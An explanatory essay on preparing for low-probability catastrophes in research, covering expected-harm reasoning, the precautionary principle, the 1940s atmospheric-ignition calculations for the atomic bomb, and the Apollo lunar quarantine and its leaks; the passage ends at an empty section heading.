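# Preparing for Unlikely Catastrophes in Scientific Research

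## The argument for preparing for unlikely catastrophes

Precautionary research is scientific work whose planners look for, limit and prepare for possible severe harms before taking the risky step. The term covers the few projects with a low or unknown chance of a very large disaster. During the Second World War, physicists asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In the 1970s, biologists feared that bacteria with foreign DNA might escape and cause disease, and some developers of artificial intelligence now warn that their field could cause human extinction. Ordinary laboratory safety is a poor guide for these projects because it mostly protects the people in the building. It also relies on a long record of accidents, which doesn't exist for harms that would reach everyone on Earth.

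General calls for this kind of foresight date back to at least the 1990s. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the American atomic bomb programme in 1944, suggested in his 1995 Nobel Peace Prize lecture that scientists take a voluntary oath like the one doctors take. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. The American judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion as a "minimum estimate". Phillips-Robins (2022) cites this figure in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a study of how US federal agencies should treat such dangers.

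### From a small probability to a duty to prepare

The argument starts from expected harm, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of the loss. A laboratory accident with a one-in-ten chance of killing twenty people has an expected harm of two deaths. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive has an expected harm of 8,000 deaths, 4,000 times as many. Posner values the loss of everyone alive at $600 trillion, which gives the same one-in-a-million risk an expected cost of $600 million. His valuation is low, because it amounts to $75,000 per person.

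The expected loss is larger if future generations count. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a review of five cases by a research group that studies the future of AI, cites an estimate of between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>54</sup> people still to come. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then mean an expected loss of between ten million and 10<sup>48</sup> lives, though the upper figure is too large to guide decisions. Whether people who never come to exist can be victims is a question for moral philosophy, but the argument does not depend on the answer, since 8,000 expected deaths is already a great many.

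The 8,000 is an expected value, not a forecast. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, reports that US regulators accepted a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million from chemicals that damage DNA. If everyone on Earth took a dose carrying that risk, about 8,000 people would develop cancer. The experiment, by contrast, would almost certainly kill nobody, but if it went wrong it would kill everyone. Multiplying the probability of harm by the number of people harmed gives much the same result in both cases, so it doesn't capture this difference. Anyone who thinks that the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the individual deaths has a reason to be stricter about the experiment than about the chemical.

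Some losses also leave no chance of repair or of learning. Engineers make aircraft safer by studying crashes, but as AI Impacts points out, an atomic bomb test that ignited the atmosphere would have left no survivors to record the result. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that regulators who do not know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is should secure an "option" to prevent it later, accepting a disadvantage now, such as a delay, to keep the choice open until they know more.

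Preparation should fall to researchers because they usually see the danger first. They know what the experiment is before any funder, regulator or journalist does. They also gain the most if it goes ahead, which is the argument for independent review by people with no such stake. Insiders cannot be relied on to speak up, because they may lose colleagues or funding if they give a warning. In its five cases, AI Impacts found that scientists by default preferred to discuss extinction only among themselves.

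Preparation is easiest early, before anyone has built the machine, hired the staff or staked a career on the result. But this is also when people know least about the hazard, so some early effort will go into dangers that prove imaginary. Waiting for governments to step in is not a promising alternative. Phillips-Robins lists the reasons they neglect rare disasters: people tend to ignore small probabilities and events outside their experience, those who pay for prevention cannot keep its benefits to themselves, and voters do not reward politicians for averting a disaster fifty years away. The US Supreme Court has also allowed agencies, in some circumstances, to treat a small and uncertain risk of disaster as zero.

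### Where the arithmetic strains

Multiplying a probability by a loss works well when both numbers are reliable. For a catastrophe they seldom are, and the safety argument itself may contain a mistake in its theory, model or calculations (argument failure).

The size of the loss also causes problems. Many hazards have fat tails, which means that extreme events are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Phillips-Robins illustrates this with share prices. The largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 index between 1871 and 2021 was about 50 per cent, whereas the expected largest rise under a bell curve with the same average and spread would be about 16 per cent. Pandemics follow a similar pattern, with the few worst ones accounting for most of the deaths. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that if the tail is fat enough, and society dislikes risk in the way economists usually assume,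 the expected loss becomes infinite and society ought to spend nearly everything it has on prevention. Capping the loss at the value of human survival avoids this conclusion, but the answer then depends heavily on the value chosen.

A related worry is called fanaticism. If extinction is bad enough, a far-fetched story about extinction outweighs any ordinary good cause, and a crank could halt any experiment by claiming that it will destroy the world. Rejecting this reasoning is harder than it looks. If a gamble's chance of success is lowered slightly and the number of lives it would save is raised enormously, the new gamble looks better than the old one. After enough of these changes, the chance of success is almost nil, but anyone who refuses the last gamble has to say which change made the gamble worse.

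Phillips-Robins has a partial answer. Claims of gigantic effects deserve less initial belief, and on some models of rational updating, a claim's credibility falls faster than its claimed payoff rises. Policymakers should therefore begin with the numbers and then also ask for a plausible case in words. For a research hazard, that would seem to mean a mechanism, a chain of steps from experiment to disaster that specialists can check, which the crank does not have.

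### Four kinds of preparation

The first step is to work out how the disaster might happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Often the best anyone can produce is a risk bound, an upper limit on the probability based on theory or observation. The true probability may be far lower, so quoting a bound of one in a million as the chance of disaster makes the danger look better understood than it is.

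Researchers can also restrain the work by leaving out the most dangerous experiment, doing it in a weaker form, or agreeing to a moratorium, which pauses a defined kind of work until stated conditions are met. Containment allows the experiment but puts barriers around it, such as a sealed room or the use of a microbe too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A response plan assumes that all other precautions have failed, and it must set out who raises the alarm, who can shut the work down and which medicines are in stock.

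These measures affect different parts of the calculation. An estimate may show which of the other measures are worth paying for, but it doesn't change the hazard itself. Restraint and containment mainly lower the probability of disaster, while a response plan lowers the loss. Which measures are useful depends on the hazard. Nobody can contain a burning atmosphere or plan a response to one, so preventing that disaster depends on the estimate and on somebody's willingness to stop. A pathogen takes time to spread, so an early alarm or a vaccine might save most of the people in its path.

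Restraint also needs someone who can impose it or a community that will keep to it. Active SETI, the deliberate sending of messages to possible extraterrestrial civilisations, had neither. Critics feared that the messages might attract hostile listeners, and nobody could assign a probability to this. According to AI Impacts, a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted principles in 2007 under which a broadly representative international body would decide whether to transmit. The principles never came into force. In 2015 a group of 28 scientists and business leaders asked for a worldwide discussion before any more messages were sent, and another transmission followed in 2017.

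### How much evidence of safety is enough

Even when the estimated risk of a catastrophe looks low, someone has to decide whether it is low enough. Philosophers discuss this problem as inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision must depend on how serious a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He added that it would be instructive to know how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, and whether they had consciously considered the problem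 in this form.

Critics replied that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave the decision about what to do to the people who act on the report. Rudner thought this reply failed, because a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted a hypothesis about what that probability is. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, holds that the critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, though she defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

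Douglas gives a more concrete answer, from research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of liver tumours in female rats, and regulators came to rely on it. Pathologists read the same slides again in 1980 and 1990, and each reading gave different tumour counts. The seven experts who read them in 1990 disagreed about some slides and settled those by majority vote. Calling every borderline slide harmless will produce false negatives, which may leave the public with too little protection, while calling every one cancerous will produce false positives, which may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, since the livers of the heavily dosed rats showed other damage that an expert would recognise. The tumour count a regulator receives already depends on these choices,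 and no one who uses it later can remove their effect.

A better test would reduce both kinds of error, but it costs money (Douglas gives about $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats), and for a hazard to the whole world nobody can run the trial fifty times and count the failures. The balance between a false alarm and a missed catastrophe therefore matters more. A simple calculation shows how much more. Let *B* be the benefit of going ahead, *L* the loss in a disaster, measured in the same units, and *p* the probability of the disaster. The expected harm *pL* stays below the benefit only if

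*p* < *B* / *L*.

A project that would save 1,000 lives but could kill 8 billion people is acceptable only if the chance of disaster is below one in 8 million. This threshold is the acceptable-risk limit, the highest probability of disaster at which a project may still go ahead. Including the lowest estimate of future people in the loss reduces the limit to roughly one in 10 billion. Research in physics or biology may establish the probability of disaster (*p*), but experiments cannot determine the benefit (*B*) or the loss (*L*), because both depend on what people value. A scientist who declares a risk negligible has therefore made a value judgement, even if it is unstated.

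### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and diplomats have dealt with the same problem through the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of proof of harm is no reason to put off protective measures. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces a forerunner to German environmental policy in the 1970s. Under the best-known weak version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". The qualifier "cost-effective" leaves a good deal of room for argument. The earlier Bergen Declaration of 1990 refers only to "measures", and Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, treats its wording as perhaps the most widely accepted.

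Strong versions of the precautionary principle require proof that an activity is safe. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists produced in 1998, calls for precaution whenever an activity raises threats to health or the environment. It places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity, so a researcher would have to demonstrate safety before starting. Taken literally, this forbids everything, since no one can disprove every risk. The same complaint comes up in debates over particle colliders.

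Sunstein rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle but later proposed a narrower one for extreme cases. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that when a catastrophe is possible, regulators have good reason to guard against the worst case. Part of his argument is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. The rest depends on the difference between risk, where one can give probabilities, and uncertainty, where one cannot.

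Phillips-Robins thinks that difference has no place in practical policy, because anyone who makes a choice, even to do nothing, acts as though some probability were true, and would do better to state it and improve it. Read, by contrast, believes that most human decisions cannot be reduced to calculation, and that ignorance strengthens the case for precaution, because the less we know, the less we can rule out a devastating outcome. Part of Read's point holds even if we assign probabilities. Suppose that a leaked microbe would most likely kill 100 people, but that there is a 1 per cent chance that it would kill 10 million. The expected toll of a leak is then about 100,000 deaths, nearly all of them from the 1 per cent chance, which is the part that the researchers do not understand.

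### The victims of caution

Delay can also kill people. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives over ten years, with a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term harm. A regulator who always picks the option with the least bad worst case would have to reject the drug, which is surely a mistake. Even if the harm would affect ten million patients, the expected number of victims is 100.

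But the drug example is an objection to considering only the worst case, and the drug is easily justified when we compare expected harms. The same comparison must count the harm of a pause. If a line of research would save 1,000 lives a year, a one-year moratorium would lead to 1,000 deaths, which are also irreversible. If the research carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone alive, its expected harm is 8,000 deaths, so the pause is justified only if work done during it removes more than an eighth of the risk. A moratorium during which nobody studies the hazard or builds a barrier will usually fail that test.

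Sunstein's deeper objection to the strong principle is that it is "literally paralyzing". Regulating and not regulating both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. For example, research on new pathogens might start a pandemic or provide the means to stop one. He argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people consider some of the risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, for instance, and trust nature too much.

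Read answers that this misreads precaution. A person who never leaves the house for fear of traffic is not being careful, because lack of exercise is also dangerous. One has to judge what is precautionary "in the round". This is sensible but concedes much of what Sunstein wanted, since judging in the round means comparing the dangers on each side. Read accepts that such comparisons are partly calculable but denies that calculation can settle most of them. Other defenders would apply the principle only to threats above some level of plausibility, and they then need a number to set that level.

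So the strong form fails as a rule for deciding whether research should go ahead. Sunstein's objection applies much less to the weak form, which only removes an excuse for inaction. Neither form provides a way to choose between precautions. Phillips-Robins gives the example of an official preparing for a pandemic. No available policy rules out the worst case, several would make it less likely, and some of those cannot be combined. To choose among them, the official needs estimates of what each would achieve.

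## Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, 1942–1946

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at the University of California, Berkeley, to work on the theory of an atomic bomb. Its energy would come from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. The group also considered a second weapon, later called the hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion would make light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist who was keen on this second weapon, asked what the same heat would do to the air. Nearly four-fifths of the air is nitrogen, whose nuclei also release energy when they fuse. If the first fusions heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

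J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train east to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton was on holiday at a Michigan lake. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that he was the leading expert on how light scatters off electrons, which affects how fast very hot air cools. By Compton's later account, they concluded that further experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite. Work on the bomb continued in the meantime.

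Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, was sceptical from the start. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled checking whether two nitrogen nuclei could fuse in this way and finding it "incredibly unlikely". He thought this quickly convinced Teller, and also Oppenheimer when he returned from Michigan. At Los Alamos, Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who worked it out in much more detail.

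Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943, but only references to it have turned up. People usually quote Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin. It dates from 1946, the year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. The Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, gives the date as April, while Batzel (1975), *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, a letter by the director of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, gives 14 August. Some popular accounts mistakenly treat the report as the clearance for Trinity. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), for example, dates it to six months before the test. The wartime argument was probably similar, but we cannot tell from LA-602 exactly what the physicists knew when they fired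 the first bomb.

### The calculation in LA-602

A fire spreads only if the burning part heats its surroundings faster than they cool. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller applied the same test to air. A nuclear reaction could spread only if each newly heated region gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy.

They began with the gain. The reaction they feared most was the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Chemical burning releases a few electronvolts per atom. Nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged, and two nitrogen nuclei need about 8.5 MeV to touch. Nobody had measured how often they would then fuse, so the three physicists assumed that they always would. In numbers, this gave each nucleus a target area, or cross section, of 2 barns (a barn is 10<sup>-24</sup>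 square centimetres). One version of the calculation ignored the repulsion altogether, and the other allowed for it at low energies. The energy gained per nucleus per second is

*G* = ½ *N* ⟨σ*v*⟩ *Q*,

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> in ordinary air), σ is the cross section, *v* is the relative speed of two nuclei and *Q* is the 17.7 MeV. The brackets denote an average over all collisions, and the half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

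The main loss is radiation. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off X-rays each time they swerve past a nucleus. Ordinary air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy leaves the hot region and no longer helps drive fusion. To find the rate of loss, *R*, the three physicists worked out the temperature at which electrons radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it.

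The "safety factor" is the ratio of loss to gain, *R*/*G*. While it is above 1, the reaction dies out. The calculated factor was above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the temperature rose, because hotter nuclei fuse more often and the electrons do not heat up as quickly. In their abstract, reprinted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, the physicists called this decrease "the only disquieting feature". The factor fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

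A margin of 1.6 is thin. The gain is proportional to the cross section, so a true value of 3.2 barns, instead of the assumed 2, would have removed the margin at that temperature. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were uncertain. They meant 2 barns to be too high, so they expected the real margin to be wider.

They also asked whether a bomb could heat enough air to start the reaction. The alpha particles from fusion travel about 57 metres through air, so a hot region with a smaller radius would lose much of its energy as they escaped. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. They thought at most 1 per cent of it would, which raises the requirement to at least 150 million kilograms. The Trinity bomb, at about 20 kilotons,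 fissioned roughly one kilogram. A hydrogen bomb worried them more, because less of its energy would escape as radiation.

Compton scattering gave a further margin of safety. In a large fireball, X-rays collide with electrons before escaping, and they usually gain energy because the electrons are so hot. The hot air therefore loses energy faster as the burning region grows. The physicists expected this to stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

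The last page is more guarded than the abstract. The three physicists thought that even a reaction which stopped that soon might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactivity. They could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". They considered it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, was less cautious in 1947, writing that "science and common sense" had assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere.

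### What later measurements found

The further work took years. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a dedicated accelerator in the early 1950s to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse. For security reasons, nobody told Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists doing the measurements, what they were for. The group published its results in 1953, after the first hydrogen bomb test.

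The measurements supported the calculation. Nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the three physicists had assumed, and a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees. The safety factor was lowest at a temperature tens of thousands of times higher. Wiescher and Langanke add that the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Union's 50-megaton Tsar Bomba in 1961, did not reach the conditions for ignition.

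The Trinity fireball was opaque at first, so radiation did not escape freely. The calculation relies on radiation carrying energy away, but trapping the radiation doesn't help the air ignite, because the radiation itself absorbs so much energy. Batzel calculated that burning all the nitrogen in a volume of air would heat it to less than 0.0015 MeV, with over 99 per cent of the energy in the radiation. His laboratory simulated a 375-megaton explosion, assuming a nitrogen cross section five times the geometric size of the nuclei. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy.

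In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, Weaver and Wood (1979) asked what it would take to start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air or the oceans. They found that the air could not sustain one at all, and that the oceans could do so only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

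LA-602 left out the reaction in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. This reaction has nothing to do with ignition, but Wiescher and Langanke report that bomb tests had doubled the atmosphere's share of carbon-14 by the 1960s.

### Compton's three in a million

LA-602 gives a ratio of energies, not a probability. The best-known figure for the chance of disaster comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's interview with Compton, published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three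 million, which would be one-ninth as high.

Three in a million would be an acceptable-risk limit, and AI Impacts calls it the only documented attempt to set one for this danger. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected harm at the limit is

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900,

or about 7,000 deaths. With the lowest estimate of future people included, it rises to 30 million. If only people then alive count, the limit is reasonable for a project that would save more than 7,000 lives, and the war was killing many thousands of people every day. But Compton also told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which suggests a much lower limit, perhaps zero.

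In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He believed that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus, questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. AI Impacts, however, notes that Compton lived until 1962 without disputing the article, and concludes that he probably did accept a three-in-a-million chance.

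Three years of silence is weak evidence, but Compton may well have had such a limit in mind. It is less likely that anyone calculated a probability just below that limit. To turn a safety factor into a probability, the physicists would have had to estimate how likely each assumption was to be wrong, and by how much. LA-602 contains no such estimates.

Bethe's reply is right about the physics, but it does not settle how sure the physicists could have been in 1945. Ignition is impossible if air always loses energy faster than it gains it, but the calculation showing this could have contained a mistake. The debate over particle colliders later produced a formula for this kind of risk. Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at Trinity than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from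 known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a motive to make it look safer.

At the test, Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension. His own worry was only that the bomb might not go off properly. The flash was so long and bright that James Conant, a senior administrator of the American bomb effort, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

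### Who decided

The people who judged the risk were also building the bomb. Compton and Oppenheimer decided to continue before anyone had done the detailed calculations. Teller raised the concern and supervised the work that dismissed it, and Bethe helped to design the bomb's initiator. They had as much to lose as anyone, so there is little reason to suspect bad faith. But their review was not independent, and it seems to have been incomplete even within the project. Bethe said that Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's better ones. If Buck's account is also true, Compton had set the limit on acceptable risk that those calculations were supposed to meet.

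Some officials heard of the problem. AI Impacts quotes a project scientist who complained that it "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", and that people there kept sending the question back. In Germany, a related question reached Hitler. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction was certain to stay under control and got no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler disliked the idea of turning the Earth into "a glowing star". But according to Nautilus, the German bomb was held back by physicists' doubts that they could finish one in time to affect the war, rather than by this concern.

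There was good reason for secrecy during the war, since a public debate would have told Germany about the bomb. The case for secrecy was weaker afterwards. Bethe discussed the question publicly in "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?", published in the *Bulletin* in March 1946, but the detailed calculation, LA-602, stayed classified until February 1973, so outside physicists could not check the argument for 27 years. (Wiescher and Langanke give 1979 as the year of declassification, but Batzel's 1975 letter already lists LA-602 as declassified.)

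At least one outsider, the Nobel prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman, objected. In March 1946, with the United States planning an underwater bomb test, he wrote to Bethe that the water might ignite. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. His larger worry was that the public might turn against science if it later learned that the safety argument had been flimsy. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, received a copy of the letter, but it is not clear that anything changed as a result.

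### Castle Bravo

Experts in the same field also got some of their calculations wrong. In 1942 the Berkeley group thought a fission bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, but Bethe recalled that igniting it turned out to be very difficult. The error delayed a weapon and harmed nobody.

The error in the Castle Bravo test was much more serious. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. They knew that neutrons would split the lithium-6 in the fuel and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They neglected the fuel's lithium-7, but fast neutrons in the explosion split that too, and the extra tritium greatly increased the yield. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

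The Bravo yield was about two to four times the prediction. An error that large in the energy gain would have exceeded LA-602's lowest safety factor of 1.6. The atmosphere would still have been safe, because no bomb could heat enough air to anything like 10 MeV. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had also deliberately overstated the danger, whereas the Bravo designers were trying to predict the actual yield. Their best estimate therefore had no such margin for a missing reaction, and the safety of the people downwind depended on that estimate.

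## Quarantine against organisms from the Moon and Mars

When NASA, the US space agency, began planning to land astronauts on the Moon, some scientists warned that the crew might bring living organisms back to Earth, which they called back contamination. The Space Science Board, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, raised the concern in 1960 and again in June 1962, and the astronomer Carl Sagan gave a similar warning that year. He was thinking of the epidemics that European explorers caused among peoples with no immunity. Scientists could not settle the question by calculation because nobody had examined any lunar soil.

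Few scientists expected to find life on the Moon, whose surface has almost no air and no liquid water. Carter (2001), in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*, reports a common view that any organisms would lie deep underground, whereas the first crews would dig only four to six inches. But a spacecraft-sterilisation expert at the aerospace company Lockheed pointed out that some of the debris hitting the Moon from elsewhere might have carried microbes. Sagan agreed that the chance of a harmful organism was extremely slim, but he worried that any that reached Earth might "multiply explosively".

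In July 1964 the Space Science Board held a conference on the danger of organisms from the Moon. Its report warned that no one could rationally rule out life on the Moon, and that lunar organisms might kill life on Earth or overrun it as crab grass takes over a lawn. According to the National Academies' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory*, the conference recommended at least three weeks of strict quarantine for the astronauts and "absolute biological barriers" around the samples.

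### A committee with a say over NASA

NASA paid little attention to the scientists at first, but it had to listen to other government departments because they had legal powers over what entered the country. According to Carter, the Department of Agriculture claimed authority over anything that might harm plants, the Department of the Interior over threats to fish and wildlife, and the Public Health Service over communicable diseases. In 1965 James Goddard, head of the government's Communicable Disease Center, warned that immigration officials would not admit the returning astronauts unless NASA changed its plans for recovering them. NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, which ran the Apollo flights, argued that the lunar surface was surely sterile. The health officials rejected this and said that an effective quarantine would be worth $50 million.

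NASA's Administrator and the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, agreed to set up a joint committee, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a copy of an official NASA history. The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination began work in early 1966. It set quarantine policy, and in theory all the regulatory agencies had to approve before scientists could receive any samples. But NASA held nine of its 17 seats, and, according to a National Academies timeline, the committee had no specified voting procedures. It also had no control over the spacecraft's design, which was already well advanced.

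### From the ocean to Houston

Under the original plan, a crane would lift the capsule out of the Pacific, still shut with the crew inside, and put it on an aircraft carrier, where the astronauts would pass through a tunnel into a sealed trailer. In October 1966 NASA found that no American carrier had a crane rated to lift the capsule in high seas. The astronauts would therefore have to climb out in the water, wearing sealed suits called biological isolation garments, and enter the trailer on the ship.

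The trailer would take them to the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston, a new building with living quarters for the crew on one side and a sample laboratory on the other. Air pressure inside was lower than outside, so air would leak inwards. Technicians would open the sample boxes in a vacuum chamber, working through gloves fixed in its walls. Biologists would then expose animals, plants and cell cultures to about 1.2 kg of lunar material, 5 per cent of the expected haul, and watch for disease. To keep the programme manageable, they looked only for infectious organisms and gave up the search for other kinds of life.

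The sealed suits could not solve the problem of dust, which the astronauts would carry into the capsule on their clothes. The capsule vented to the atmosphere at 10,000 feet on the way down, and after splashdown a valve circulated air through the cabin and let it out again. The National Academies report that engineers in Houston considered a filter for the first vent but found it too heavy, at 30 lb. They also refused to filter the valve, because a filter would weaken the ventilation and attaching it to a floating capsule would endanger the recovery team.

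In April 1969, three months before the landing, the committee's chairman, David Sencer, wrote to the head of NASA that if organisms could escape during recovery, the rest of the expensive quarantine was useless. His committee had considered recommending a delay to the first mission. Instead, it asked NASA to add a filter on later flights, and on the first flight only if doing so would not delay it.

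In May, Houston proposed cheaper measures. The crew would vacuum their spacesuits and seal them in bags before leaving the lunar lander, and a current of oxygen would blow dust back towards the lander as they moved between the two craft. During the 63-hour flight home, the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin air would also trap particles. The crew of Apollo 10, who tested the lander in lunar orbit, then advised against taking off the suits in the cramped lander because someone might damage a window. The committee accepted this advice too. According to Apollo Explorer, it certified the laboratory as fit for containment on 5 June.

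### The leaks

The laboratory's own tests gave little support for that certificate. An inspection in December 1968 had found 140 deficiencies. During a simulation in March 1969, containment failed in every laboratory in the building, and all the mice died. Technical staff thought the June simulation was no better, according to the National Academies, but the acting director called it a success.

On 25 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 splashed down, a photographic technician picked up a film magazine that Buzz Aldrin had dropped on the Moon and found his hand covered in black dust. On 1 August, a glove in the vacuum system ruptured, sending two technicians into quarantine, and four days later a leaking steriliser exposed four more people. Apollo Explorer lists all three incidents. After Apollo 12, a cut glove sent 11 people into quarantine, and some others who might have been exposed fled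 before the guards arrived.

Many breaches of the quarantine went unreported. The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) explains that many of the physical scientists and technicians thought the Moon was obviously sterile. They also knew that the capsule had already been open to the Pacific, so they saw no point in being strict in Houston. The Council judged the quarantine a failure because any lethal lunar microbes would have infected the Earth "in two places", the Pacific Ocean and Houston.

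In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes*, the historian Degroot (2023) compares what officials knew with their assurances to politicians and the public that the safeguards were impermeable. The coverage in *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not* stresses his finding that NASA knew the procedure was probably inadequate. Sencer's letter supports this finding, since it described the main weakness three months before the flight. Degroot concludes that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed" (quoted in IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined*).

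The quarantine was not necessarily all for show. *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a tiny chance of harmful life justified careful measures. NASA spent heavily on a danger that most of its engineers thought imaginary (Degroot puts the cost at well over $100 million). But most of the money went on the laboratory, and the escape route that would have been cheapest to close was left open.

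### The crew against the planet

NASA argued in its defence that the astronauts were in real danger, while the risk from lunar germs was remote. Gus Grissom had nearly drowned in 1961 when his capsule sank before anyone could hoist it out of the sea. The engineers feared that lifting an unopened Apollo capsule would be worse. Under the quarantine rules, human life came first, and staff would break quarantine if the capsule began to sink or a fire broke out in the crew's quarters.

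This is hard to justify by expected harm. About 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969. Even if lifting the sealed capsule had been certain to kill all three astronauts, it would have been the better choice if it removed more than a 1-in-1.2-billion chance of a disease that killed everyone. The actual danger to the crew was far smaller, so an even smaller chance of disaster would have justified a sealed recovery. Nobody could have shown that the risk from lunar organisms was that low.

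But the calculation assumes that a sealed capsule would have kept the organisms in. Given how often the laboratory leaked, sealing the capsule might only have moved the escape from the Pacific to Houston. A delay would have been more useful, since it would have given NASA time to fit filters, strengthen the lifting gear and get the laboratory working, without putting any astronaut at risk. The obstacle was President Kennedy's promise of a landing before the end of the decade, and the National Research Council thinks this pressure forced the committee to accept half measures.

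The rule on medical emergencies is harder to defend. An astronaut who fell too ill for the laboratory to treat would go to an ordinary hospital. Sagan and the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal noticed that a dangerous lunar infection might be the cause of such an illness. A plan to bring hospital equipment and doctors into quarantine would have protected both the patient and the public.

### The end of the lunar quarantine

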